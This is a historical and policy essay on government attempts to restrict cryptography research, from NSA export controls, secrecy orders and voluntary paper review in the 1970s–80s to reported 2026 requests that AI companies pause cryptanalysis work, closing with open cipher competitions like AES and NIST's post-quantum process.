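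### A warning about arms exports

In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society that published much of the new research. He warned that American arms-export regulations covered cryptography, and that authors might need the government's permission to publish. In his view, presenting a paper to an audience that included foreigners could count as exporting a weapon. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters at *Science* found out he worked for the NSA.

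Hellman and two of his students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present papers at an IEEE symposium that October. Stanford's lawyer thought presenting them was legal but was not sure a court would agree. He told Hellman that the university would defend him but could not pay a fine or serve a jail sentence for him. He also advised against letting the students speak, because a long court case would be harder on them than on a tenured professor. The students stood on the stage while Hellman presented their work, and the government took no action.

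The Senate's intelligence committee investigated and concluded that nobody at the NSA had prompted Meyer to write. The NSA history supports this, but it also describes the agency as looking for a way to keep cryptography from going public, and lists Meyer's idea among the options the agency was considering. By then it was probably too late. In August 1977 *Scientific American* described RSA, a public-key method that Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman had devised at MIT. The three offered a technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people asked for it.

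### Secrecy orders on inventions

The government had clearer legal authority over patent applications. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can issue a secrecy order, which withholds the patent and forbids the inventor to disclose the application's contents.

In October 1977, the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor there. About six months later, Davida received a secrecy order. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he described the principles of his invention to anyone except federal agents. The Patent Office gave no reason and no end date. The 1951 act allowed appeals, but according to Wallerstein the office did not tell Davida whether he could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler that they planned to sell. Both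 cases caused a public outcry, and the office lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' in October.

The US government tried again in 1987, with a secrecy order on a method of zero-knowledge identification, which lets people prove they know a secret, such as a password, without revealing it. The inventors, who included Shamir, worked in Israel and had already lectured on the method, so there was little left to keep secret. This time the NSA helped get the order lifted, and Shamir thanked the agency for it.

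These orders could apply only to people who sought patents. A professor who just published a paper had no reason to deal with the Patent Office.

### Grants and a proposed law

The National Science Foundation, a government agency, funded much academic cryptography. NSA officials visited the foundation in 1977 to ask for a say in these grants. The foundation agreed to send them proposals for comment but kept the right to make its own decisions. The NSA had already reviewed Rivest's application for the most important grant, which paid for RSA, but he had described his plans so generally that the reviewers had no comment.

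In the summer of 1980, Inman objected to new proposals from Adleman and Rivest. The NSA believed that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security, and it suggested that both men discuss NSA funding instead. Adleman feared that his work would be classified. The foundation funded him despite the NSA's objection, but told him to report any results that might need classification and to hold them back for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them. MIT objected to these terms for Rivest, partly because it already sent its cryptography research to the NSA when it circulated the work to other experts. MIT and the foundation agreed on different wording, and Rivest received his grant in September 1981.

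Inman also wanted a new law. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about how to make nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The NSA's lawyer drafted a weaker version for cryptography, under which a new board could have restricted sensitive material for up to five years and violators could have gone to prison for five years. The draft did not advance because many in Congress and the White House wanted to loosen the Pentagon's control over trade.

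The government could not rely on existing law instead, because by 1980, as Foley explains, the Justice Department had concluded that applying the arms-export regulations to publications was unconstitutional. Inman had to settle for asking authors to show the NSA their papers voluntarily, under a system designed by the Public Cryptography Study Group.

### Export controls on products

The government could still control the export of encryption products. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), most products with keys longer than 40 bits still counted as munitions in the mid-1990s. A bit is a 0 or a 1, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A machine that needed a year to try every 56-bit key could try every 40-bit key in about eight minutes.

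These controls lasted much longer than the attempts to restrict publication. American companies had less reason to develop strong encryption if they could not sell it abroad. But foreign companies could read the published research and build their own versions, so the controls limited American companies' sales more than they limited foreign access to strong encryption.

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining how it worked. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export license, and he sued in 1995. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that the First Amendment protects source code as speech, and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on it. President Clinton moved commercial encryption off the munitions list the same year, but exporters of strong encryption still needed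 licenses, and Bernstein continued his case.

In May 1999 a panel of appeals court judges agreed with Bernstein by two votes to one. The court withdrew that decision so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. *Bernstein v. United States* therefore never produced a binding appeals court precedent. Under the new rules, companies could export most commercial encryption after a single review, and people could post public source code online after notifying the government. The court's decision added to the pressure on the government, as did American companies that were losing sales to foreign competitors.

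### The Data Encryption Standard

While the NSA was trying to limit public cryptography, it also helped create the most widely used public cipher of the time. In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards asked companies for a cipher that could protect the government's unclassified data. IBM had already begun developing one to protect messages from cash machines. The NSA gave the leader of the IBM team a security clearance and worked with him to improve the cipher, which became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in July 1977.

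The NSA was divided about whether to help. Some officials worried that a good cipher would spread to foreign governments, terrorists and drug traffickers. But the agency had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was listening to American government and defense industry phone calls on a large scale. This made protecting American communications seem more urgent. Officials also hoped that a single popular standard would drive out competing ciphers, so the agency would have fewer to worry about.

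They aimed for a cipher that would resist every attack except trying all the keys, with a key short enough that someone with very expensive equipment could try them all. According to the NSA history, the agency asked IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. That gives about 72 quadrillion possible keys, 256 times fewer than 64 bits would have given. The National Research Council describes a larger cut, from the 128 bits in IBM's original version.

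The bureau published the whole algorithm but not the reasons for its design. Critics were especially suspicious of the S-boxes, eight tables that replace each group of six bits with four bits. Without them, a codebreaker could solve the cipher with fairly simple algebra, so a designer would probably hide a weakness there. At a workshop in September 1977, IBM said that the NSA had learned something sensitive while testing the cipher and had asked the company not to discuss it. Hellman and others suspected that the agency had built in a "trap door" that would let it read encrypted messages.

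The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) reported that the NSA had not tampered with the design, although it had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient. In his 1979 speech, Inman called the accusation that the agency had intervened and weakened the standard "totally false." This was misleading, because the NSA had pushed for the shorter key. Inman later told Stanford Magazine that the aim had been to protect people and companies against everyone except a country making a dedicated effort to break the code.

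### What the S-boxes were hiding

IBM's secret was an attack called differential cryptanalysis. Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team had known about the attack by 1974 and had designed DES to resist it. After talking to the NSA, they decided not to explain the design, because doing so would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers.

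DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. Each round combines message bits with key bits, so that a key bit of 1 flips the message bit and a key bit of 0 leaves it alone, and then passes the results through the S-boxes. An attacker who doesn't know the key soon loses track of a single message. But if the attacker can get the machine to encrypt two messages that differ in chosen places, the key flips the same positions in both, so the attacker knows how the two S-box inputs differ without knowing the key.

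The S-boxes turn some input differences into particular output differences more often than chance would. In one of Coppersmith's examples, 32 pairs of inputs share a certain difference, and 8 of those pairs produce the same output difference. If the 16 possible output differences were equally common, each would come from only 2 pairs. An attacker can combine these likely changes across rounds, look for pairs of encrypted messages that differ as predicted, and use them to work out bits of the key.

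IBM's rules allowed no more than 8 of the 32 pairs to produce the same difference, so a pattern has at most a one-in-four chance of surviving each S-box. The team also arranged the cipher so that a pattern would have to pass through an average of at least 1.6 S-boxes per round, or about 19 over 12 rounds. If the S-boxes act independently, these chances multiply, and the pattern has at most a 1 in 4^19 chance of surviving, or 1 in 275 billion. The attack that outsiders eventually published needed about 160 trillion chosen messages, over a million gigabytes of data, and the attacker would have to get all of it encrypted on a machine that held the secret key.

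Coppersmith had an interest in defending his own cipher, but the S-boxes are public, so anyone can check them against his rules. Outsiders had already worked out several of those rules by studying the S-boxes. This is good evidence that the secret part of the design made DES stronger, at least against this attack.

The critics were right about the key. At a workshop in 1976, most participants thought that a machine able to try every key would take 2 to 10 years to build, cost $10 million to $12 million, and need six months to ten years to complete the search. One predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. In 1998, when the standard was 21 years old, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. Most of the scientists whom the Senate committee consulted had expected the standard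 to protect unclassified data for at least 5 to 10 years, and no publicly known machine found a DES key within that time.

### How long the secrets lasted

The American government had little success in stopping outsiders from publishing their own discoveries, but it and its partners were better at keeping secret what they already knew.

Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, discovered public-key encryption before the university researchers did. James Ellis showed in 1970 that it was possible. In 1973 Clifford Cocks found essentially the method now known as RSA, and in 1974 Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. Hellman and his student Whitfield Diffie published the general idea and a method like Williamson's in 1976, and RSA followed in 1977. GCHQ did not reveal until 1997 that its staff had been first.

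| Discovery | Known in secret | Found by outsiders | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | 1970 | 1976 | 6 years |
| RSA method | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | 1974 | 1976 | 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | 1988 to 1990 | 14 to 16 years |

Differential cryptanalysis became public gradually. Bert den Boer used some of its ideas in 1988 to break a simple version of FEAL, a Japanese cipher. Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES in 1989 without explaining how he did it, and in 1990 he, Eli Biham and others began to publish the method. Biham and Shamir noted in the preface to their book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, that IBM's earlier knowledge had come to light only shortly before the book went to the publisher.

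Outsiders probably found public-key encryption sooner than differential cryptanalysis because they could see that they needed it. Anyone planning a large computer network would notice that strangers had no safe way to share a key, and a solution would be easy to recognize. Fewer people were working on the problem that differential cryptanalysis solved. In 1982 the field still had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year and had few modern ciphers to practice on.

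The design of DES may also have made the attack harder to discover. Outsiders wanted to break DES more than any other cipher, but IBM had designed it to make differential cryptanalysis extremely difficult, so a researcher who tried something similar on the full cipher would have seen little sign of success. FEAL gave much clearer results and led Biham and Shamir to the first version of their attack.

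There are too few cases to tell how much each of these reasons mattered. The 1974 date for differential cryptanalysis is the latest possible one, because the NSA may have known about it before IBM did. But in every case the secrecy ended because other people made the same discovery, so better security at the NSA or GCHQ would not have prolonged it.

Until outsiders rediscovered differential cryptanalysis, designers who didn't know about it could easily leave their ciphers vulnerable to it, as FEAL's designers did. This suited the NSA when it wanted to read a foreign government's messages, but it was bad for anyone who relied on such a cipher for protection.

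### Inman's later view

In 2014, Inman thought publication had done less damage than he had expected. Few people outside governments wanted encryption at first, so the new methods spread slowly and foreigners encrypted less of their traffic than the NSA had predicted. "You had a supply but no demand for it," he told Stanford Magazine. Hellman added that people who use strong encryption often make mistakes, such as choosing bad keys, that let an intelligence agency read their messages anyway.

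The NSA still keeps most of its successes and failures secret, so outsiders cannot fully check Inman's assessment. But in 1994 a panel of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, reached a similar conclusion: American communications intelligence was better than ever despite advances in public cryptography. Both judgments mainly concern the early decades. Encryption later became standard in phones and messaging services, and the FBI now complains that it cannot read criminals' messages. The harm Inman feared may therefore have arrived late and affected the police more than the NSA.

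He also changed his mind about what the country needed. If he were deciding again, he said, he would want to know how quickly the researchers could produce systems to protect companies' secrets as well as the government's. The theft of some of the F-35 fighter jet's designs had convinced him that weak security outside the government could badly damage national security. Hellman had made a similar argument in 1977, when he warned Stanford's lawyer that inadequate commercial cryptography was itself a security threat.

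### The cost of wartime secrecy orders

The orders against Davida and the Seattle engineers lasted only months, too short to show how compulsory secrecy affects research. The Second World War provides much better evidence. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies a program under which the US Patent Office ordered about 11,200 inventions into secrecy, roughly one in every 25 applications. Cryptography was among the ten most affected fields. At the height of the war, the office kept more than half of the applications in those ten fields secret.

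In November 1945 the office canceled nearly all the orders at once, so an invention from 1940 could have stayed secret for five years, but one from early 1945 for only months. Gross used this difference to measure the effect of longer secrecy, comparing the secret patents with others of the same type and year. This avoids the bias in simply comparing secret and ordinary patents, since officials tended to choose the more important inventions for secrecy. Secret patents eventually received over 1.5 times as many citations as typical patents of the same type and year.

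Among inventors without contracts from the government's main wartime research office, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited later than those from 1940. The gap came mainly from citations in patents that other inventors filed three or four years after the secret ones, and it then faded. The country seems to have lost several years of follow-up work because the 1940 patents stayed secret longer, though other inventors don't seem to have abandoned the ideas for good. Gross found no such effect for the research office's contractors, who could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers.

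Firms were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected field if the government had made a larger share of their wartime applications secret. This effect lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest among small firms and those without research contracts. Some firms may have kept inventing without applying for patents, but Gross doubts that this explains the whole pattern, because large firms would then have reacted more strongly than small ones.

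Secrecy also kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogs of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from wartime patents. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogs, but almost none of those from secret patents did. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

The orders seem to have kept the inventions out of print. Gross followed 1,143 new technical terms from wartime patent titles through later patents, and most of them through millions of digitized books. Terms from secret patents were no more common than the others until 1945, when their use jumped. Other wartime censorship probably contributed, and word counts cannot show what foreign spies learned. The government also had advantages it lacked in 1977, because it was fighting a war and paying for much of the research it wanted to keep secret.

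## Did review before publication work in cryptography?

The NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers ran for about ten years with few public disputes. It caused researchers little trouble but gave the agency no way to stop a determined author. In 2026, when AI companies began finding weaknesses in widely used cryptography, the NSA reportedly asked for much more.

### A system that authors could ignore

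In 1980, at Admiral Inman's request, the American Council on Education convened the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. According to Wallerstein, the group at first did not want national security to limit its options, but it eventually agreed to assume that some restraint was necessary.

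The NSA wanted compulsory review. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) describes two versions that the agency proposed to the group, one based on review before publication and the other on criminal penalties afterward. Both covered information "likely to have a discernible adverse impact on the national security." Under either version, publishing an article on cryptography without a license from the agency would have been a crime.

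The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy the country needed. Its members had neither sought nor received security clearances, so the NSA could not show them classified evidence. They also thought researchers would be more likely to cooperate if review were voluntary.

Under the plan they recommended, the NSA would consult the professional societies and decide which research areas it wanted to see papers from. An author would send a paper to the agency and to a journal at the same time. The agency would promptly return it with any requests for changes, cuts or a delay, and would explain them "to the extent feasible." An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Participation was voluntary, and authors and journals could publish regardless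 of what the agency or the committee advised.

An author determined to publish therefore did not need to appeal. The committee was more useful to someone who wanted to cooperate but suspected that the NSA was asking too much. But government officials would have chosen all five members, and the NSA might have refused to explain its reasons to members without a clearance.

George Davida, the professor whose invention the Patent Office had placed under a secrecy order, was the only member to reject the plan. He opposed any restraints on this research. He argued that basic research is hard to separate from knowledge that applies directly to working systems, so a rule meant to restrict that knowledge would also restrict basic research. He also feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review, and that the NSA would use the group's report to argue that controls were necessary.

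Davida had some reason to worry. Pierce reports that the NSA, which the plan did not bind, threatened to enforce restrictive laws when many researchers failed to cooperate. In August 1982, three government departments forced more than 100 unclassified papers out of an optical engineering conference in San Diego by threatening arms-export penalties. But review of cryptography papers was still voluntary at the end of the decade.

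### What the NSA received

Foley, citing a congressional hearing in March 1982, reports that authors had submitted 25 papers without mishap. Wallerstein's history, which the National Academies published later that year, puts the number at about 46. Both could be right if about 21 more papers arrived between the two counts. The NSA thought that two of the 46 had implications for national security, and it resolved both cases to the satisfaction of everyone involved.

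Pierce, by contrast, wrote in 1984 that the system had failed, and quoted a book on the NSA that said researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. That seems too strong. The field published fewer than 100 papers a year at the time, so if the 46 papers arrived over 18 months, the NSA saw at least 30 percent of the field's output. Many may have come from MIT, which was already sending the agency all its cryptography research. Markoff (1989) reported in *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* that many universities and corporate laboratories were cooperating, though some mathematicians still refused.

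Earlier attempts at voluntary censorship may help explain the mixed response. In the First World War, the US government asked reporters to follow rules, but publications that had not joined the scheme printed the restricted information. Compliance was generally good in the Second World War, when a new Office of Censorship issued a narrow code listing the types of military information that might help the enemy. The cryptographers worked in peacetime, and the NSA had been reluctant to tell them which topics worried it.

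The agency wasn't satisfied with the arrangement either. It disliked the precedent and thought it dangerous for authors to send papers to journals before the agency had finished reading them. It mainly feared that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, would be published and seriously damage national security. It expected this to become more likely as more people entered the field.

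Even a prompt review could come too late. Martin Hellman told Stanford Magazine that researchers facing legal limits on publication would "give 100 talks before they submit it." Researchers with a major result would also have the strongest reason to ignore the NSA's advice. Steven Aftergood, an expert on government secrecy, pointed out that people who make a breakthrough want others to know about it, so they are not neutral judges of whether to publish. Hellman admitted that this was true of him during the dispute of the 1970s, when he listened to his ego instead of working out what was right. He still thinks he would have done most of the same things, but he was disturbed that he might have reasoned the same way about something as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

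Forty-six papers were too few to show that the NSA's fear was exaggerated. Even if one paper in 16 had been a blockbuster, the first 46 would have had a 5 percent chance of including none. The closest to a blockbuster in the following years was probably differential cryptanalysis, the attack that IBM had kept secret. Biham and Shamir published it while working in Israel, where American researchers' promises to cooperate made no difference.

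The review system was running by early 1982 and was still in use in August 1989. According to Stanford Magazine, it lasted a decade, after which, Inman recalled, it "fell apart" because people had found so many new uses for cryptography. There seems to be no public total of the papers it handled. An NSA spokeswoman told Markoff in 1989 that the agency approved about 93 percent of submissions, which means it objected in some way to about seven in 100, compared with about four in 100 in the 1982 figures. Nobody can say how much the review kept out of print without knowing how many authors made the changes the agency wanted.

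### Ralph Merkle's paper

One dispute did become public. Ralph Merkle, a former student of Hellman's who had joined Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, wrote a paper on fast encryption that would not need expensive equipment. Xerox showed it to government officials while seeking a license to export a computer program, and according to the company, the NSA said it would prefer that Xerox not publish the paper. The NSA may have objected because Merkle discussed the design of S-boxes, the part of the Data Encryption Standard that IBM and the NSA were still refusing to explain.

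Xerox held the paper back. On July 13, 1989, John Gilmore, a computer consultant in San Francisco, released it on Usenet, an early network of online discussion groups. In his post, *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available* (Gilmore, 1989), he wrote that a division of Xerox sold a lot to the NSA and that he had heard the agency was threatening to take its business away. "Happily, however, I do not sell anything to the NSA," he added. His message went to more than 8,000 sites around the world. He had broken no criminal law, and Xerox did not sue him. Merkle sent the same sites a short letter saying he disagreed with what Gilmore had done.

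The NSA's objection seems to have made the paper better known. Merkle had given copies to several colleagues for comment, as researchers normally do, and one of them passed a copy to Gilmore out of concern that the agency was restricting it. Legal force might not have worked better. In 1979 the government got a court order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about nuclear weapon design, but had to ask for the order to be lifted when the information came out elsewhere.

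The case also shows that a voluntary request can put a good deal of pressure on a company. A professor could easily ignore the NSA, but Xerox needed an export license and did business with the agency. Xerox's vice president for research insisted that the company had made a business decision unrelated to NSA pressure. Even if that was true, the company made the decision for Merkle. An appeal committee that advised authors would have been little help to an author whose employer had already agreed not to publish.

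Outsiders could not tell whether a review had happened. The NSA said it had no record of one, while Xerox said the agency had asked it not to publish. Xerox had submitted the paper for an export license, so it may never have entered the voluntary system. The agency could therefore report a high approval rate without counting papers it had discouraged by other means.

### The AI companies' unpublished findings

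The NSA's concern about a blockbuster discovery became relevant again in 2026, this time because of work at AI companies. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) posted on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the government's newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. These findings are separate from the results on lattice cryptography that Anthropic published in November.

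The two companies did not name the affected algorithms. They said they had promptly told the US government about the weaknesses and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when." They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

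Jim VandeHei's Axios report *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) traces the private talks to the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

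The New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted them to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the NSA, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, describes plans for broader rules. People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the NSA would be the first to see any significant findings about breaking codes. Companies would also have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that the NSA had already shown companies its proposals, but Reuters could not establish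 whether they would be binding, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply.

The proposed first look would address the NSA's 1982 complaint that papers reached journals while it was still reviewing them. Pierce explains that the executive branch generally can't block a private publication in advance unless Congress has authorized it or the author works for the government or has a contract with it. The clearances might let the government stop company researchers from publishing too, because people normally sign a secrecy agreement to get a clearance.

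Clearances would also exclude many researchers. American AI companies employ experts from around the world and would have to seek exemptions for them or reserve important work for Americans. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

### Did the companies pause?

Accounts differ on whether the companies paused. Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their joint statement. VandeHei wrote that the administration had asked the companies to pause, but that it was unclear whether all of them had. Reuters' sources said that all three had done so at the NSA's request. They said Google nearly stopped its cryptography research in November, and Anthropic had been on hold since October.

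The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment, and OpenAI referred Reuters to the joint statement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies handle such sensitive research and "who sees what when." He described encryption as a special case because the government has a strong interest in it.

The accounts may conflict less than they seem to. A company could stop looking for new attacks but still test what its models can do, and Anthropic and OpenAI said they carry out such tests before releasing a model. Anthropic's publication of its lattice papers on November 30 doesn't disprove a pause that began in October, because the company could have finished the research earlier. Whether the accounts conflict largely depends on what each source means by a pause, and neither the companies nor the NSA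 has published the terms of the request.

### Should the research slow down?

Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts part of the government's position. She is an MIT professor who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, for her work on the foundations of cryptography. She welcomes cooperation between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, and thinks researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully, especially when people need time to fix the affected systems. But she opposes slowing the research itself.

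She mainly argues that people can trust a cryptographic system only after experts have tried hard to break it, and that AI gives experts a powerful new way to try. She also thinks nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories. If American researchers slow down, rivals may still find the same weaknesses, and defenders will learn about them later than they could have.

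Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in people trusting cryptography. But others without that interest have made similar arguments. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Academies, 1996) describes a 1982 National Academy of Sciences review, which concluded that "security through secrecy" would discourage research and eventually weaken American technology enough to harm the country's security. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not.

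Governments have sometimes kept such a monopoly for years, as with differential cryptanalysis, but few outsiders were looking for the same methods then. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months and that some estimates put Chinese AI models only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, the pause used up about two-thirds of the American lead. That may overstate the loss, because a general lead in AI is not necessarily a lead in breaking codes.

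Officials' fear of theft is the best argument for a pause, since China can't steal a discovery that nobody has made. Whether a pause helps depends on how long it lasts and how quickly people can replace vulnerable systems. Suppose American companies would find another weakness in six months and a rival would find it by itself in three years. If replacing the affected systems takes two years after the companies find the weakness, defenders finish six months before the rival finds it. A six-month pause would remove that margin, and a one-year pause would give the rival six months to exploit the weakness.

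That calculation changes if the rival can steal the finding. A rival that steals it as soon as the companies make the discovery has two years to use it before the defenders finish. A short pause to improve security could then be worthwhile, but a long one would be harder to justify, particularly if the companies had already secured the work. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to share Goldwasser's concern, because they cited her in their statement for the point that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

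### How the two arrangements compare

The study group's system applied only to papers and left researchers free to work on whatever they liked, whereas the 2026 request reportedly applies to the research itself.

| | Voluntary review in the 1980s | Reported arrangements in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The author, or sometimes an employer | The companies, after consulting the government; the NSA would have more say under the proposed rules |
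| Who can appeal? | The author, to a committee of five | No known procedure |
| Who learns of the finding? | The NSA, the journal and often colleagues, then usually everyone | A restricted group at the companies and in government |
| Can outsiders check the review? | Partly, because an author can publish the paper and describe the NSA's objections | Very little, because the findings and the terms of the request are secret |

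The companies may be as legally free to refuse as Xerox was, but the government has other power over them. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He doesn't suggest that officials used this power to get the companies to pause, but a company waiting for approval of its next model would have good reason to agree. The researchers have less choice than a professor had in the 1980s, because they would have to persuade or defy their employer as well as the NSA.

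A company could challenge a formal order in court, but an informal request involves no decision to challenge. An appeal committee like the study group's could help. Its members would need clearances to examine the findings, and some should come from outside both the NSA and the companies, since the agency and a company might agree on a delay that was bad for everyone else. Foreign researchers would still have to rely on a committee they had no part in choosing.

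The public has learned more this time than it did about differential cryptanalysis, which the designers of other ciphers had to discover for themselves. In 2026 the government told people to move to newer cryptography, and the companies said they would move most of their own systems by the first half of 2027. People can follow the government's advice without knowing the details of the weakness, but they cannot easily decide what to replace first if they don't know which systems are affected.

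They also have to trust an agency with conflicting interests, since a secret weakness could help the NSA protect American communications and also break foreign codes. Outsiders could not tell whether a delay was giving defenders time to act or giving the agency time to read more messages. The first public warnings did not make the danger much clearer. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out that on December 2 the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but said in a joint statement with two other federal bodies the same day that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true if the danger is serious but some way off.

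In the 1980s, an author who thought the NSA was being unreasonable could publish the paper and let other experts judge. The companies can't do that now without revealing the weakness. They could instead publish a digital fingerprint of each finding, a short code computed from the document that reveals nothing useful about its contents. When they released the document, anyone could recompute the code and confirm that the companies had not changed the text. This would show what they knew by a certain date, but outsiders would still need the NSA's records to learn what the agency had done with the knowledge.

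## Did open design make cryptography safer and more trusted?

Under open design, the designers of a cipher publish it in full and let anyone try to break it before people rely on it. The US government has chosen its main new encryption standards this way since 1997, so there is a long record of which designs resisted attack and which ones people trusted. Secure designs were not always the trusted ones, and some sound designs stayed under suspicion for decades.

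### How the Advanced Encryption Standard won

By 1997 the Data Encryption Standard's 56-bit key had become too short. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formerly the National Bureau of Standards, decided to find a replacement through an international competition. Berson's *The AES Project* (2020) is an admiring account of the competition. Berson is a former president of the cryptographers' research association, to which almost all the entrants belonged.

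NIST held a public workshop on the rules, then asked for entries in September 1997. Entrants had to publish their whole design and let everyone use it without paying royalties if it won. No law required anyone to publish a cipher, so a company that preferred secrecy could stay out, but then its cipher could not become the standard.

Fifteen teams presented their designs at a conference in August 1998. Each team had good reason to attack the others' designs, and Richard Schroeppel, who had designed one of the entries, broke a rival called MAGENTA while its designers were still presenting it. At a second conference in March 1999, researchers compared the entries' security and speed. NIST cut the field to five that year. It held a third conference in April 2000 and on October 3 chose Rijndael, designed by two young Belgian cryptographers. Berson remembers people being surprised that an American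 agency had picked a foreign design, but not suspicious, because everyone had seen the evidence.

The NSA did not enter the competition, though some of its staff badly wanted to. The agency was advising NIST on the candidates, and its leaders saw that competing as well would destroy trust in the result. In 2003 the NSA approved the new standard, known as AES, for protecting classified information.

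AES has held up well. The best published attack on the full cipher with a 128-bit key, from 2011, takes about a quarter as much work as trying every key, which is still far too slow to be practical. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an improved attack that the company's AI had found on a version with fewer rounds of scrambling. The attack did not break the full cipher.

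Reviewers did miss a problem in how people programmed AES. Many AES programs look up values in tables, and NIST wrote in its final report that these lookups were not vulnerable to timing attacks, in which an attacker learns about the key from how long the computer takes. In 2005 Daniel Bernstein recovered an AES key from a server by timing its replies. The times varied because a computer can fetch recently used parts of a table faster than the rest.

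### Late discoveries in the post-quantum competition

In 2016 NIST opened a larger competition for post-quantum cryptography, meaning public-key methods that should resist quantum computers. It accepted 69 complete submissions in 2017. NIST's *Workshops and Timeline* (2017) lists six public conferences between 2018 and 2025. NIST announced the first three finished standards in August 2024 (NIST, 2024).

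Researchers broke 20 of the 69 submissions, or 29 percent, during the first round, which ended in January 2019. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) counts a design as broken if someone has shown that its smallest proposed version is easier to attack than AES with a 128-bit key. Many of these attacks would still be too slow to carry out. The paper cites an earlier estimate from the AES competition that a new cipher had about a one-in-three chance of a public break within a year.

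Most of these early failures did no harm, since nobody depended on the designs yet. Two failures in 2022 were more worrying because they came so late. Rainbow was a method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Its public key was a set of equations that are very hard to solve unless you know how the designer built them. Rainbow had been public since 2005, and NIST had made it one of three signature finalists. In February 2022 Ward Beullens published an attack that recovered a private key for the smallest version in an average of 53 hours on a laptop. Larger keys would have stopped the attack but removed Rainbow's advantage over simpler designs.

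SIKE let two people agree on a secret key by following hidden paths between elliptic curves. To make their paths lead to the same place, they also had to send each other extra points on those curves. NIST moved SIKE to the fourth round on July 5, 2022. On July 30, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published a way to use the extra points to find the secret in about an hour on one processor core. They relied on a theorem published in 1997. The method behind SIKE had been public for 11 years, but apparently nobody who knew the theorem had thought of applying it.

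A third late discovery came in 2026. In May, NIST had advanced nine additional signature designs, according to The Hacker News (2026). HAWK was the only one based on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two researchers had already shown that HAWK would be much easier to break if its lattice had an extra symmetry, but they had not found one. In July, Anthropic announced that Claude had found such a symmetry after working with one of the company's researchers for about a week.

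### What reviewers miss

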